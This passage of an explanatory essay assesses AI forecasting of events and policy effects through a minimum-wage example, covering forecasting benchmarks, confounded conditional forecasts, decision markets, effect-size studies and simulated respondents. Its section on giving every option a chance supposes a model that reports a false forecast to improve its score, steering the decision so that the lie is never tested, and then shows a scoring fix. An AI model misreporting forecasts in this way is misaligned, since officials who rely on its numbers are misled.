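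AI systems took about nine months to catch up with superforecasters, if the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is right. The post put a system from the startup Cassi AI in the lead. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if they were, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore couldn't separate these systems from the superforecasters, though this doesn't prove they were equally accurate.

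On the market questions alone, Cassi ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores from the public data in August. Higher scores are better, and answering 50% to every question earns 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of ordinary models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same, with the market price in the prompt | 68.1 |
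| Anyone who copies that price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Much of what looks like forecasting skill comes from the market price, which humans and tournament systems could all use. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied that price. After allowing for the number of tests, he found that no entry clearly beat it, including Cassi and the superforecasters. This is a serious limitation for policy advice, because a model has no market price to use when it forecasts youth employment under a wage rise that the government may never adopt.

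The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. They come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, and ForecastBench adjusts for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which they had little chance to do here. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but teamwork and updating would plausibly have improved the human scores. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

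Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026 it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero would be a tie, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

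On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on it. Contestants earned points for being close to the truth for as long as possible, on questions such as the price of Brent crude. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest lasts only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

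AI systems now forecast public events a few months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters, a much higher standard than Tetlock's experts met. But an official who types a question into a chatbot isn't using one of these systems. Metaculus built bots that were each a single model given some news and a standard prompt, and none of them reached the top ten in the spring contest.

A model with a good Brier score can also make bad errors about extreme outcomes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962, given the first 12 weeks of each season. They scored the whole range of values each model gave as likely, instead of a single yes-or-no answer. More capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks, because they tended to extend the early growth too far and set the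 top of their range much too high. Yes-or-no questions about the same outbreaks didn't reveal this. Telling the models that the numbers described a disease reduced the problem but didn't reliably remove it.

Unemployment rarely grows like an epidemic, so the same error may not affect a minimum-wage forecast. But the advice in the earlier example changes only if more than 74,000 jobs are lost. A good record of predicting whether unemployment will rise or fall is little evidence that a model can judge the chance of such a large loss.

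### Correct forecasts that give the wrong advice

Forecasters in the contests mostly predict what will happen. The official needs two conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what would happen if the government made a particular decision. One is for raising the minimum wage and the other is for leaving it alone. Statisticians can score only the forecast for the option the government chooses, so a forecaster who is excellent on adopted policies could be hopeless on rejected ones without anyone noticing.

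A further problem would remain even if both forecasts were correct. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely next year, and the wage rise adds 0.3 percentage points to unemployment in either case. Suppose also that the government can tell in advance which is coming and prefers to raise wages in a boom.

| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government raises the wage | 90% | 10% |
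| Unemployment without the rise | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Unemployment with the rise | 4.8% | 6.8% |

The forecaster doesn't know whether a boom or a slump is coming. But if the government raises the wage, there is a 90% chance that it did so in a boom, so the correct forecast of unemployment is

0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 6.8 = 5.0%.

If the government leaves the wage alone, there is a 90% chance of a slump, and the correct forecast is

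0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.3%.

An official who compares the two will conclude that the rise cuts unemployment by 1.3 points, when it actually adds 0.3 points. The error comes from differences in the economy. Even without a rise, unemployment would average 4.7% in the circumstances where the government acts and 6.3% where it doesn't, a difference of −1.6 points. Adding the true effect of 0.3 gives −1.3. If the government preferred to raise wages in slumps instead, with the same percentages reversed, the rise would appear to add 1.9 points.

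Scoring the forecasts makes this worse. Averaged over booms and slumps, unemployment would be 5.8% if the government always raised the wage and 5.5% if it never did, and the official needs these two numbers. But in the cases where the government raises the wage, a forecaster who predicts 5.8% will have an average squared error of 1.0, while a rival who predicts 5.0% will have 0.36. In the cases where it doesn't, the error is again 1.0 for a forecast of 5.5% and 0.36 for a forecast of 6.3%. Over many such decisions, the forecaster whose numbers lead to the right choice will have the worse record.

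Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write the two quantities as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) in *ForecastBench-Sim*. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens, for whatever reason. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen without changing anything else beforehand. Commercial services have begun to offer both. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate function if they control the condition, because that makes the question causal. The distinction is sound, but having a separate function for causal questions doesn't make the answers accurate.

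There is little evidence on how well models handle either kind of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the essay expected gradual improvement but wouldn't guess whether AI was yet better than an average smart person.

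Researchers can test the causal question in a computer game by copying a saved game, changing one thing and continuing both versions. Lee and colleagues did this in Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. They switched one civilisation's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better when told of the change, though the researchers present these runs as a demonstration.

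Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with eleven models in the same game. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a change would raise or lower a quantity. But in the main setting, all eleven were worse at predicting the size of the effect than someone who always predicted no effect. For example, if a change adds 0.3 points and a model predicts 0.9, its error is 0.6, twice the error of predicting no effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for dummy changes, which should have made no difference, as for real ones. GLM-5.3 ranked first at ordinary forecasts of quantities, second at predicting the size of effects and eighth at predicting their direction. A game with simple rules is only weak evidence about an economy, but these results don't support the idea that a good forecaster must also be good at predicting effects.

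### Letting a market choose the policy

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use markets to compare policies. In a decision market, traders bet on an outcome such as unemployment in two markets, one for the case where the government adopts the policy and one for the case where it doesn't. The government picks the option whose market price implies the better outcome, and the organisers refund all bets in the other market. Hanson calls this form of government futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and officials use market prices to decide which policies will meet them.

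The problem in the boom-and-slump example affects any such market that only advises. If the government keeps its habit of raising wages in booms, well-informed traders will set the prices at 5.0% and 6.3%, and the market will recommend the rise for the wrong reason. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces this objection to *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H. The post describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. Her election and an attack both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power, so the market price would make her look dangerous even if she had no effect on the risk.

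The blogger Dynomight uses vitamin D to make the same point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels of the vitamin have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Traders would be right to bet that these people will live longer, but the market price wouldn't measure the benefit of taking a vitamin D pill.

If the government promises to follow the prices whatever it thinks of the economy, its habit no longer matters. But using the prices to choose the policy can still distort them. A trader betting a week before the market closes knows that the government will adopt the rise only if later traders favour it, perhaps because a new study finds that it works well. The trader will therefore price the rise as though such news were likely to arrive, which favours policies with very uncertain effects. Defenders are right that the prices can be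 wrong as long as they rank the options correctly, but in the boom-and-slump example the ranking is wrong too.

Traders may also care more about the decision than about their bets. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with forecasters who might skew their answers to get the decision they want. An employers' federation could bet heavily that unemployment will soar if the wage goes up. If the market then rejects the rise, the federation gets its money back and has paid almost nothing for its influence. Honest traders have less reason to take part, since refunded bets earn nothing. In their 2024 talk *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy*, kas.eth and Hanson still described key design questions as open.

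### Asking about each state of the economy

Forecasts from an AI require no refunds, and an official can ask for as many as the budget allows. The simplest approach is to ask about booms and slumps separately. In a boom, the correct forecasts are 4.8% with the rise and 4.5% without it. In a slump, they are 6.8% and 6.5%. Both comparisons give the true effect of 0.3 percentage points, because each holds the state of the economy fixed.

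For this to work, the forecaster has to take account of everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, including whatever the government knows. Taking account of only some of it can still leave most of the error. Suppose the forecaster can't see the true state of the economy but has a business survey that identifies it correctly 80% of the time. If the survey points to a boom, the correct unemployment forecasts are about 4.9% with the rise and 5.9% without it, so the rise still appears to cut unemployment by about 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 when the forecaster has no survey. The survey removes less than a fifth of the error because the government's decision still provides information about the economy that the survey missed.

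Officials are better placed than outsiders here because they know why the government might act. They can give the model the treasury's unpublished forecast and tell it what the minister is waiting for. They should include only facts settled before the decision. If they ask the model to hold constant the number of job vacancies after the rise, for example, the answer will leave out any effect that works through vacancies.

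Astral Codex Ten suggests scaling this up. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, although no study has shown how well it works. Even then, nobody can tell from the forecasts whether the list is missing a variable, since the forecasts can be correct even when the list is incomplete.

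### Giving every option a chance

A forecaster can also improve its score by misreporting if the score depends on which option the government chooses. Suppose a model estimates that poverty among workers has a 50% chance of falling if the minimum wage goes up and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and the government will choose whichever option has the higher forecast. If the model reports both estimates accurately, the government raises the wage and the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead reports a 0% chance for the increase, the government does nothing and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the model scores better with the false forecast, which is never tested because the wage doesn't go up.

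A chatbot that answers one question for an official has no score to protect. The incentive appears when a government pays a supplier according to its record, or a developer uses such scores to train a model. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule fails here because only one decision takes place, and it describes a model by Yiling Chen and Ian Kash from 2011 that deals with the problem. The government publishes a rule that turns forecasts into a chance of choosing each option, and draws lots accordingly. It then divides the score by the chance of the option that came up:

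decision score = Brier score ÷ probability of the chosen option.

Suppose the government gives the option with the better forecast a 95% chance and the other one 5%. An honest model's expected Brier score is 0.95 × (0.25 ÷ 0.95) from the rise plus 0.05 × (0.09 ÷ 0.05) from leaving the wage alone. The chances cancel, leaving 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If the model falsely forecasts that the rise can't work, the rise has only a 5% chance of going ahead, but the expected score if it does is 0.5, and dividing by 0.05 restores its full weight. The total is 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59, so lying no longer improves the score. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that the method requires every option to have some chance of selection. Otherwise, one of the forecasts would never count.

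Drawing lots can also solve the boom-and-slump problem. Suppose the 90% and 10% in that example were the published odds of a real lottery instead of a description of the government's habits. A rise in a boom would get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9, and a rise in a slump a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1. These weights would offset the fact that a rise is nine times as common in a boom, so the two states of the economy would count equally. The best forecasts would then be 5.8% with the rise and 5.5% without it, and their difference is the true effect.

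*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) tries to avoid the lottery by having several forecasters compete, with each gaining only what the others lose. A forecaster then gets no advantage from steering the government towards an easily predicted option, because that makes the task easier for everyone. This removes the reason to lie but not the effect of booms and slumps, because the government still decides when to act.

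Governments rarely accept a lottery for a decision of this size. Under the 95% rule, a government convinced that the minimum wage should go up would still have to leave it alone one time in twenty. In the earlier example, the rise had a net gain of £1,038 million a year, so a 5% chance of forgoing it costs about £52 million a year on average. In return, the government gets better evidence about its forecaster, most of which will be useful only for later decisions. A smaller chance would cost less, but at 0.1% the score from the unlikely option would be multiplied by a thousand, and it would take thousands of decisions to distinguish skill from luck.

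Choosing a policy by lottery is even harder politically. A minister would have to tell low-paid workers that they lost a pay rise in a draw, and a judge who asks for the reasons behind a policy, as Cooper did, is unlikely to accept a random draw as one. If the draw selected the unpopular option, the government would face strong pressure to ignore the result. Forecasters who expected it to give in would treat that option's chance as zero, and they would again have an incentive to lie. For a single national decision, the official will therefore usually have to judge a model's predicted effects by how well the model predicts the results of trials others have already run.

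## Testing predicted effects against experiments

A randomised trial avoids the boom-and-slump problem because the government's view of the economy does not affect who gets the policy. Evaluators can test a model by giving it the plan of a trial, asking it to predict the size of the effect, and comparing its prediction with the result.

Suppose the labour ministry runs a trial of job coaching for unemployed people under 25. A model given the plan predicts that coaching will raise the share in work after a year by 2 percentage points. The trial finds a rise of 4 points, so the model's error is 2 points. To average this with errors about exam marks or electricity use, researchers need a common scale, so they divide each error by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people for whom the answer is yes. If half of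 those without coaching are in work after a year, the SD is 0.5, or 50 percentage points, and the error is 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 SD.

Social scientists have made such tests easier by preregistering their trials. Before they know the results, they post a description of the treatment, the participants and the outcomes on a public registry, sometimes with a full analysis plan. A tester can turn each description into questions with numerical answers.

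A language model can predict an effect in two ways. In a direct forecast, it reads the plan and gives a number for the effect. In a simulation, it answers as each of many invented participants, some with the treatment and some without, and the researcher subtracts one group's average answer from the other's. Direct forecasts have the better record so far, though they also came from newer models.

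### Trials the model may have read about

The experimental results used to test a model need to be newer than its knowledge cutoff. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments (trials in everyday settings) published in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model chose between the real finding, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the papers appeared between 2000 and 2024, so the model may have remembered some findings instead of predicting them. Chen and colleagues also looked separately at papers from 2024, which were less likely to be in the training data, but this helps only a little because economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it.

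The test also covered only the direction of an effect. If a model correctly predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the official still doesn't know whether the loss is closer to 10,000 jobs or to the break-even of 74,000.

When Chen and colleagues put each question to the model several times, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. It had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. An official who gets the same answer after asking a model the same question five times has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right.

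### Forecasts of results published after the cutoff

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, used newer results and asked for effect sizes. Vivalt searched two public registries for studies whose findings first came out in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the registrations and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, both without seeing the results. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something.

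Most of the 14,103 questions had no clear counterpart in the finished papers. After Vivalt matched questions to results, converted them to standard deviations and removed poor matches, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. Six models answered them using only the registration, without web search or other tools. Each model was tested only on papers released after its cutoff. Astra's developer gives its cutoff as 30 April 2026, which left it with 862 questions from 21 papers.

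Half of Astra's errors were smaller than 0.053 SD. For comparison, Vivalt predicted each paper's effects with the average effect in the other papers, with a median error of 0.082 SD. Astra's mean error was 0.098 SD, compared with 0.122 for the simple average. Astra's mean is nearly twice its median because it made a few very large mistakes, which the mean squared error weights more heavily. All the models in this table answered the same 862 questions.

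| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 |

The five newer models are so close that an official has little reason to prefer one on this evidence. GPT-5.1, which has the oldest cutoff, is clearly behind.

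Some of the error belongs to the trials, because even a perfect forecaster appears to be wrong when luck distorts a result. Each trial's standard error measures how far its result is likely to be off. To remove this part, Vivalt calculated

adjusted error = average of [(forecast − result)² − (standard error)²].

For the 19 papers with usable standard errors, the adjustment reduces Astra's mean squared error from about 0.024 to 0.015, so chance variation in the trials accounts for nearly 40% of the unadjusted error.

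The models also gave 80% intervals. For five models, these contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, and Vivalt could not rule out that their true rate was 80%. GPT-5.1's intervals were too narrow and contained only 65.3%. The models generally gave wider intervals for the effects they predicted badly, so an official can use the width to see in advance which forecasts to distrust.

### What errors of this size mean for the minimum wage

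The official needs the SD of the outcome to convert these errors into jobs. Suppose 90% of the million affected workers would be in work a year later without the rise. The SD is then √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, or 30 percentage points, so 0.1 SD is 3 percentage points, or 30,000 jobs.

| | In SDs | In jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's forecast of the loss | 0.033 | 10,000 |
| Astra's median error | 0.053 | 16,000 |
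| Median error of the simple average | 0.082 | 25,000 |
| Astra's mean error | 0.098 | 29,000 |
| Error that would reverse the advice | 0.213 | 64,000 |

If a minimum wage forecast were as accurate as Astra's typical forecast, its median error would be 16,000 jobs. That error sounds tiny in SDs, but it is larger than the whole forecast job loss. The forecast couldn't distinguish a loss of 10,000 jobs from no loss or from a loss of 25,000. The interval in the invented advice, 0 to 30,000 jobs, would also be too narrow, because it would contain the true figure only about half the time instead of the stated 80%.

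Forecast errors affect the recommendation less than the forecast itself, since only an error of 64,000 jobs, four times the median error, would push the loss past the break-even. The adjusted error of 0.015 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.12 SD, or 36,000 jobs. If errors followed a bell curve with that spread, about 4% would be both in the harmful direction and large enough to reverse the advice. The 4% is rough because Vivalt's errors include more very small and very large ones than a bell curve would.

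With less favourable assumptions about what workers gain and lose, the break-even fell to 19,600 jobs. A forecast error of 9,600 jobs could then reverse the advice. The median error is well above that, so the official can't rely on the forecast to decide.

None of the 36 papers in Vivalt's sample is about a minimum wage, so minimum-wage forecasts may be more or less accurate than the sample's average. A later section discusses whether accuracy on trials carries over to national reforms.

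### Reasons for caution about Vivalt's results

Vivalt's study is a working paper by one author, dated 20 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. AI models did much of the work. Astra reviewed the questions it later answered, so the review could have favoured wording that suited it. Vivalt limited this risk by not telling the models that wrote and reviewed the questions what the results were or how she would score the forecasts.

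The 862 questions also come from only 21 papers, and two of those supply most of them. A Brazilian trial of newspaper subscriptions accounts for 319 and an American study of nursing-home admissions for 275. Vivalt gave every paper equal weight to stop these two from dominating, but each of the four papers with a single question then counts as much as the Brazilian trial. If every question counts equally instead, Astra's mean squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.025 for the simple average. Astra leads by a similar proportion either way, but with so few papers, a few unusual ones can still move the result.

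The plans for both of those large studies included findings from pilots, which are small trial runs before the main study. The nursing-home plan reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes responded to applicants. A forecaster might do well just by repeating such numbers. Without the papers that contain pilot findings, Astra's error rises to 0.023 and the simple average's to 0.038, so pilots don't explain Astra's lead.

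Leakage is harder to exclude. Findings often become public before the paper does, and Vivalt found some in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and news reports. She dropped every paper with an earlier disclosure. She also prompted the models to report any results they had already seen, and they identified some from the dropped papers but none from those she kept. She then removed the papers that each model had predicted best, which she reasoned were the most likely to have leaked. Every model still beat the simple average with ten of the 21 papers removed, so a few leaked results could not explain the models' advantage.

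The choice of comparison is a bigger weakness. An average across newspapers, nursing homes and tutoring software is easy to beat because it is the same for every policy. A competent adviser would look up earlier studies of the same policy and combine them in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to precise studies. Vivalt tried this on an older collection of development programmes, covering 47 pairs of programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each study from the others on the same pair gave a median error of 0.093 SD, worse than Astra's 0.053.

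But the effects in the older collection were larger, which makes them harder to predict. When Vivalt scaled them down to match, the meta-analyses had a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for Astra. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Economists have published a great deal on minimum wages, so the official should compare the model's number with a good meta-analysis before preferring the model.

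Models tended to do better when the registration was longer. This may only be because researchers who write detailed registrations run studies that are easier to predict, but the official loses nothing by giving the model a full description of the policy, including who is covered, when it starts and how the ministry will count lost jobs.

### Simulated respondents

Other researchers have had models play the participants in experiments. In July 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a large test of this in *Nature*, using 70 preregistered survey experiments, each with a nationally representative American sample. In a survey experiment, some participants read a message or see an image that others don't, and then everyone answers the same questions. Together the 70 experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects.

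The researchers gave GPT-4 profiles of invented Americans, with details such as age, education, ethnicity and party, along with the experimental message and the answer scale, and had it estimate each person's response. The predicted effect was the difference between the average estimated responses in the two conditions. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff, so leakage of the results into its training data is an unlikely explanation.

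GPT-4's predictions of the sizes of the effects were much worse. According to the economist Steve Bickley, its estimates were about twice as big as the real effects. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is twice what it should be. These predictions can be used as they stand to choose the best of the three messages, but not to decide whether a message is worth its cost, unless the exaggeration is regular enough to correct by halving.

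GPT-4 did less well on a second set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome at once. The German newspaper report *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (taz) describes these as large studies with field experiments, so they were also further from ordinary surveys. Minimum-wage policy is closer to this second group, because the official needs to know what employers will do, and employers' answers to a questionnaire give only a hint of that.

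Simulations are also less reliable at predicting differences between groups. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where an effect depends on something else, such as the person's age. A model would have to predict an interaction to tell whether a wage rise harms workers under 25 more than older ones.

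Researchers often call these methods silicon sampling. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that silicon sampling sometimes approximates human behaviour but is unreliable. taz quotes Josef Brüderl, a sociologist at LMU Munich, who told the German Science Media Center that he feared a degenerative process in which simulated results feed the next round of simulated data. If he is right, the published research that models learn from would gradually become less trustworthy too.

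### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Companies and researchers who simulate respondents usually check whether the answers look like those of real people, because they can do that without running a trial. A simulation can pass this check and still predict the wrong effect. Suppose a message about low pay raises public support for a higher minimum wage from 60% to 62%. A simulation that predicts 61% support with or without the message is within one point of both real figures but misses the effect. Another that predicts a rise from 50% to 52% gets the effect right, although both its figures are ten points too low.

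| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Simulation A | 75% | 77% | 2 points |
| Simulation B | 59% | 65% | 6 points |

Simulation A overestimates support by 15 points in both groups, so the errors cancel and its predicted effect is right. Simulation B's estimates of support are never more than 3 points off, but its predicted effect is three times too large. A buyer who compared only the levels of support would choose B.

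Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, showed that this happens with real data. They used an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing views and behaviour on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They gave three language models the participants' profiles and had each model answer as those people. They then compared the models with two ordinary statistical regressions that predicted the same answers from the same characteristics.

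The methods were almost equally accurate at predicting individual answers. On a 100-point scale, the language models missed a person's real answer by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, and the regressions by 23.0 and 23.7. But the language models missed the effects of the interventions by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. Accuracy on a country's individual answers was also a poor guide to accuracy on the effects there. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, where 1 would mean that they always rise together and 0 that they are unrelated. For one model, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the most accurate individual answers and the ten with the most accurate effects.

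Making a model's answers more realistic could make its predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested prompts on people who had received no intervention, as a company without trial data would have to. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that showed the model examples from similar respondents, so a company that judged prompts by realism would probably have picked it. But that prompt increased errors in the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of climate-friendly action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason through a psychological theory about values and norms, reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations and brought the overall error down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points.

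Behaviour was the hardest outcome to simulate. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11), but in one model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the theory prompt. Li and Ji infer that the models partly base their predictions of what people do on what those people think. A simulated café owner who dislikes the minimum wage might therefore dismiss staff, when a real one would complain and raise prices.

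The three models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small, cheap and old by late 2026, and larger current models might do much better. The twofold gap is also a harsh comparison, because the regressions were fitted to real people's answers, which an official doesn't have for a policy that nobody has tried. But the weak link between realism and accuracy doesn't depend on the regressions, and Li and Ji found no consistent link in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

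### How people do at the same task

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people on the 70 survey experiments, and it matched the pooled forecasts of experts on the megastudies. Human forecasters also exaggerate effects, according to taz. Bickley notes that the model's predictions and human ones were more accurate combined than either were alone. Averaging helps when two forecasters make different mistakes. If one overestimates job losses by 20,000 and the other underestimates them by 10,000, their average is only 5,000 too high.

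Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-4 and 119 experts predict the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people see each other. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for forecasts from the older GPT-3.5. Comparing a model with 119 experts is a stricter test than comparing it with the one or two advisers a minister might consult.

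For economics, the closest evidence on human forecasts is *Forecasting Social Science: Evidence from 100 Projects*, a 2025 working paper by Stefano DellaVigna and Vivalt. In her later study, Vivalt cites it among research showing that human forecasts have predictive power but also systematic errors. She didn't ask people to forecast the 1,459 results she gave the models, so her study can't show that Astra forecasts better than an economist. That comparison matters if, as she argues, AI forecasts need only improve on human judgement to be useful where no trial exists.

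### Estimating the missing outcome from tax records

Some researchers call a simulated copy of a particular person a digital twin. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which such twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they copied. The economist Raj Chetty and his co-authors use the same term for something different, which involves no language model or invented answers.

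*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) studies American job-training programmes using tax records for 327 million adults from 1999 to 2025 and training records for 105,216 participants. A machine-learning model learned from people who did not take part how earnings depend on facts such as work history, industry, age and neighbourhood. It then estimated what each participant would have earned without the training, Y(0). A programme's estimated effect is the average difference between participants' actual earnings in the tax records, Y(1), and these estimates, after a further correction for the kinds of people who tend to enrol.

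People who sign up for training may be more motivated than their twins, which could bias the comparison because tax records don't measure motivation. Earlier research using small surveys found that such comparisons often disagreed with trials. Chetty and colleagues accept that some bias remains, and they used 37 randomised trials to measure how large it usually is. Their estimates were close to the trial results, with a typical error comparable to that of the trials and 60% lower than that of the older methods.

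The measured bias can then serve as a margin of error for programmes that nobody has tested in a trial. In an invented example, the method overstates yearly earnings gains by $200 on average across the trials, and this bias varies with an SD of $500. If a new programme appears to raise earnings by $1,500, the best estimate is $1,300, and the 95% range from bias alone extends about $980 either side (1.96 × $500), or roughly $300 to $2,300. The official used Vivalt's errors in the same way for the minimum wage. Both margins are right only if the new case resembles the ones used to measure the errors.

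Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 American job-training programmes have had a randomised trial, so the method could fill a large gap. It has two drawbacks for the minimum-wage decision. It needs participants whose earnings have already changed, so it can evaluate an existing programme but can't forecast the effects of an untried one. It also needs similar people outside the programme, and a national minimum wage leaves few of them. The paper discloses a commercial interest, as Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

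### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they measured different things. Ashokkumar and colleagues' main result is about ranking effects, and Li and Ji's is about their size. A model can rank messages well and still predict every effect to be twice its actual size, as GPT-4 did. Chetty and colleagues' success isn't relevant to the dispute, because their program estimated earnings from millions of real records and did not predict the effect of something new.

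The errors Li and Ji report are larger than those Vivalt reports, even allowing for the different scales. If answers in the climate experiment have an SD of 30 points, an error of 9 points is 0.3 SD, about three times Astra's mean error. GPT-4's simulated respondents also exaggerated effects more than Astra did. In Vivalt's sample, when Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the real effect was on average 0.086 SD higher. The corresponding figure for GPT-4's simulated respondents would be around 0.05 SD.

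Part of this is probably due to simulation itself. The effect of a message is usually a small difference between two much larger numbers, and the simulation has to get both right. If each group's average is off by 5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the averages will typically be off by 5 × √2, or about 7 points. A model that forecasts the effect directly doesn't have to estimate both averages, and can use information from its training data about similar trials, including that most effects are small. The effects of changing the prompt support this explanation. Different wording greatly changed the accuracy of Li and Ji's simulations, while Vivalt tried two alternative prompts for direct forecasts and found that neither made a consistent difference.

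The models' age must account for some of the gap too. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on the same experiment, and GPT-5.1 did worse than newer models on the same trials. Li and Ji's three models were older or smaller than any that Vivalt used. Li and Ji's subject was also harder in some respects, since it included behaviour in 62 countries and not only attitudes in one. Because the studies differed in method, models and subject, nobody can calculate from them how much each difference contributed.

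Testing one current model on the same unpublished trials, both by asking it for the effects directly and by having it simulate the people involved, would separate the effect of the method from that of the model. A labour ministry with several trials in progress could do this cheaply if it files both sets of predictions before the results arrive. Until someone runs this test, an official who wants to know how many jobs a wage rise will eliminate should ask the model directly for an estimate with an interval. If a supplier's figure comes from simulated workers and employers instead, the official should ask how close its past simulations came to the effects measured in real trials, since showing that the answers look human is not enough.

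## Testing advice on past decisions and in simulated societies

Trials rarely cover a policy that applies to a whole country. But governments have raised minimum wages many times, and researchers have estimated the effects of some of those increases. An official can use those cases for a backtest, in which a model advises on a past decision using only the information available at the time. A backtest has four steps.

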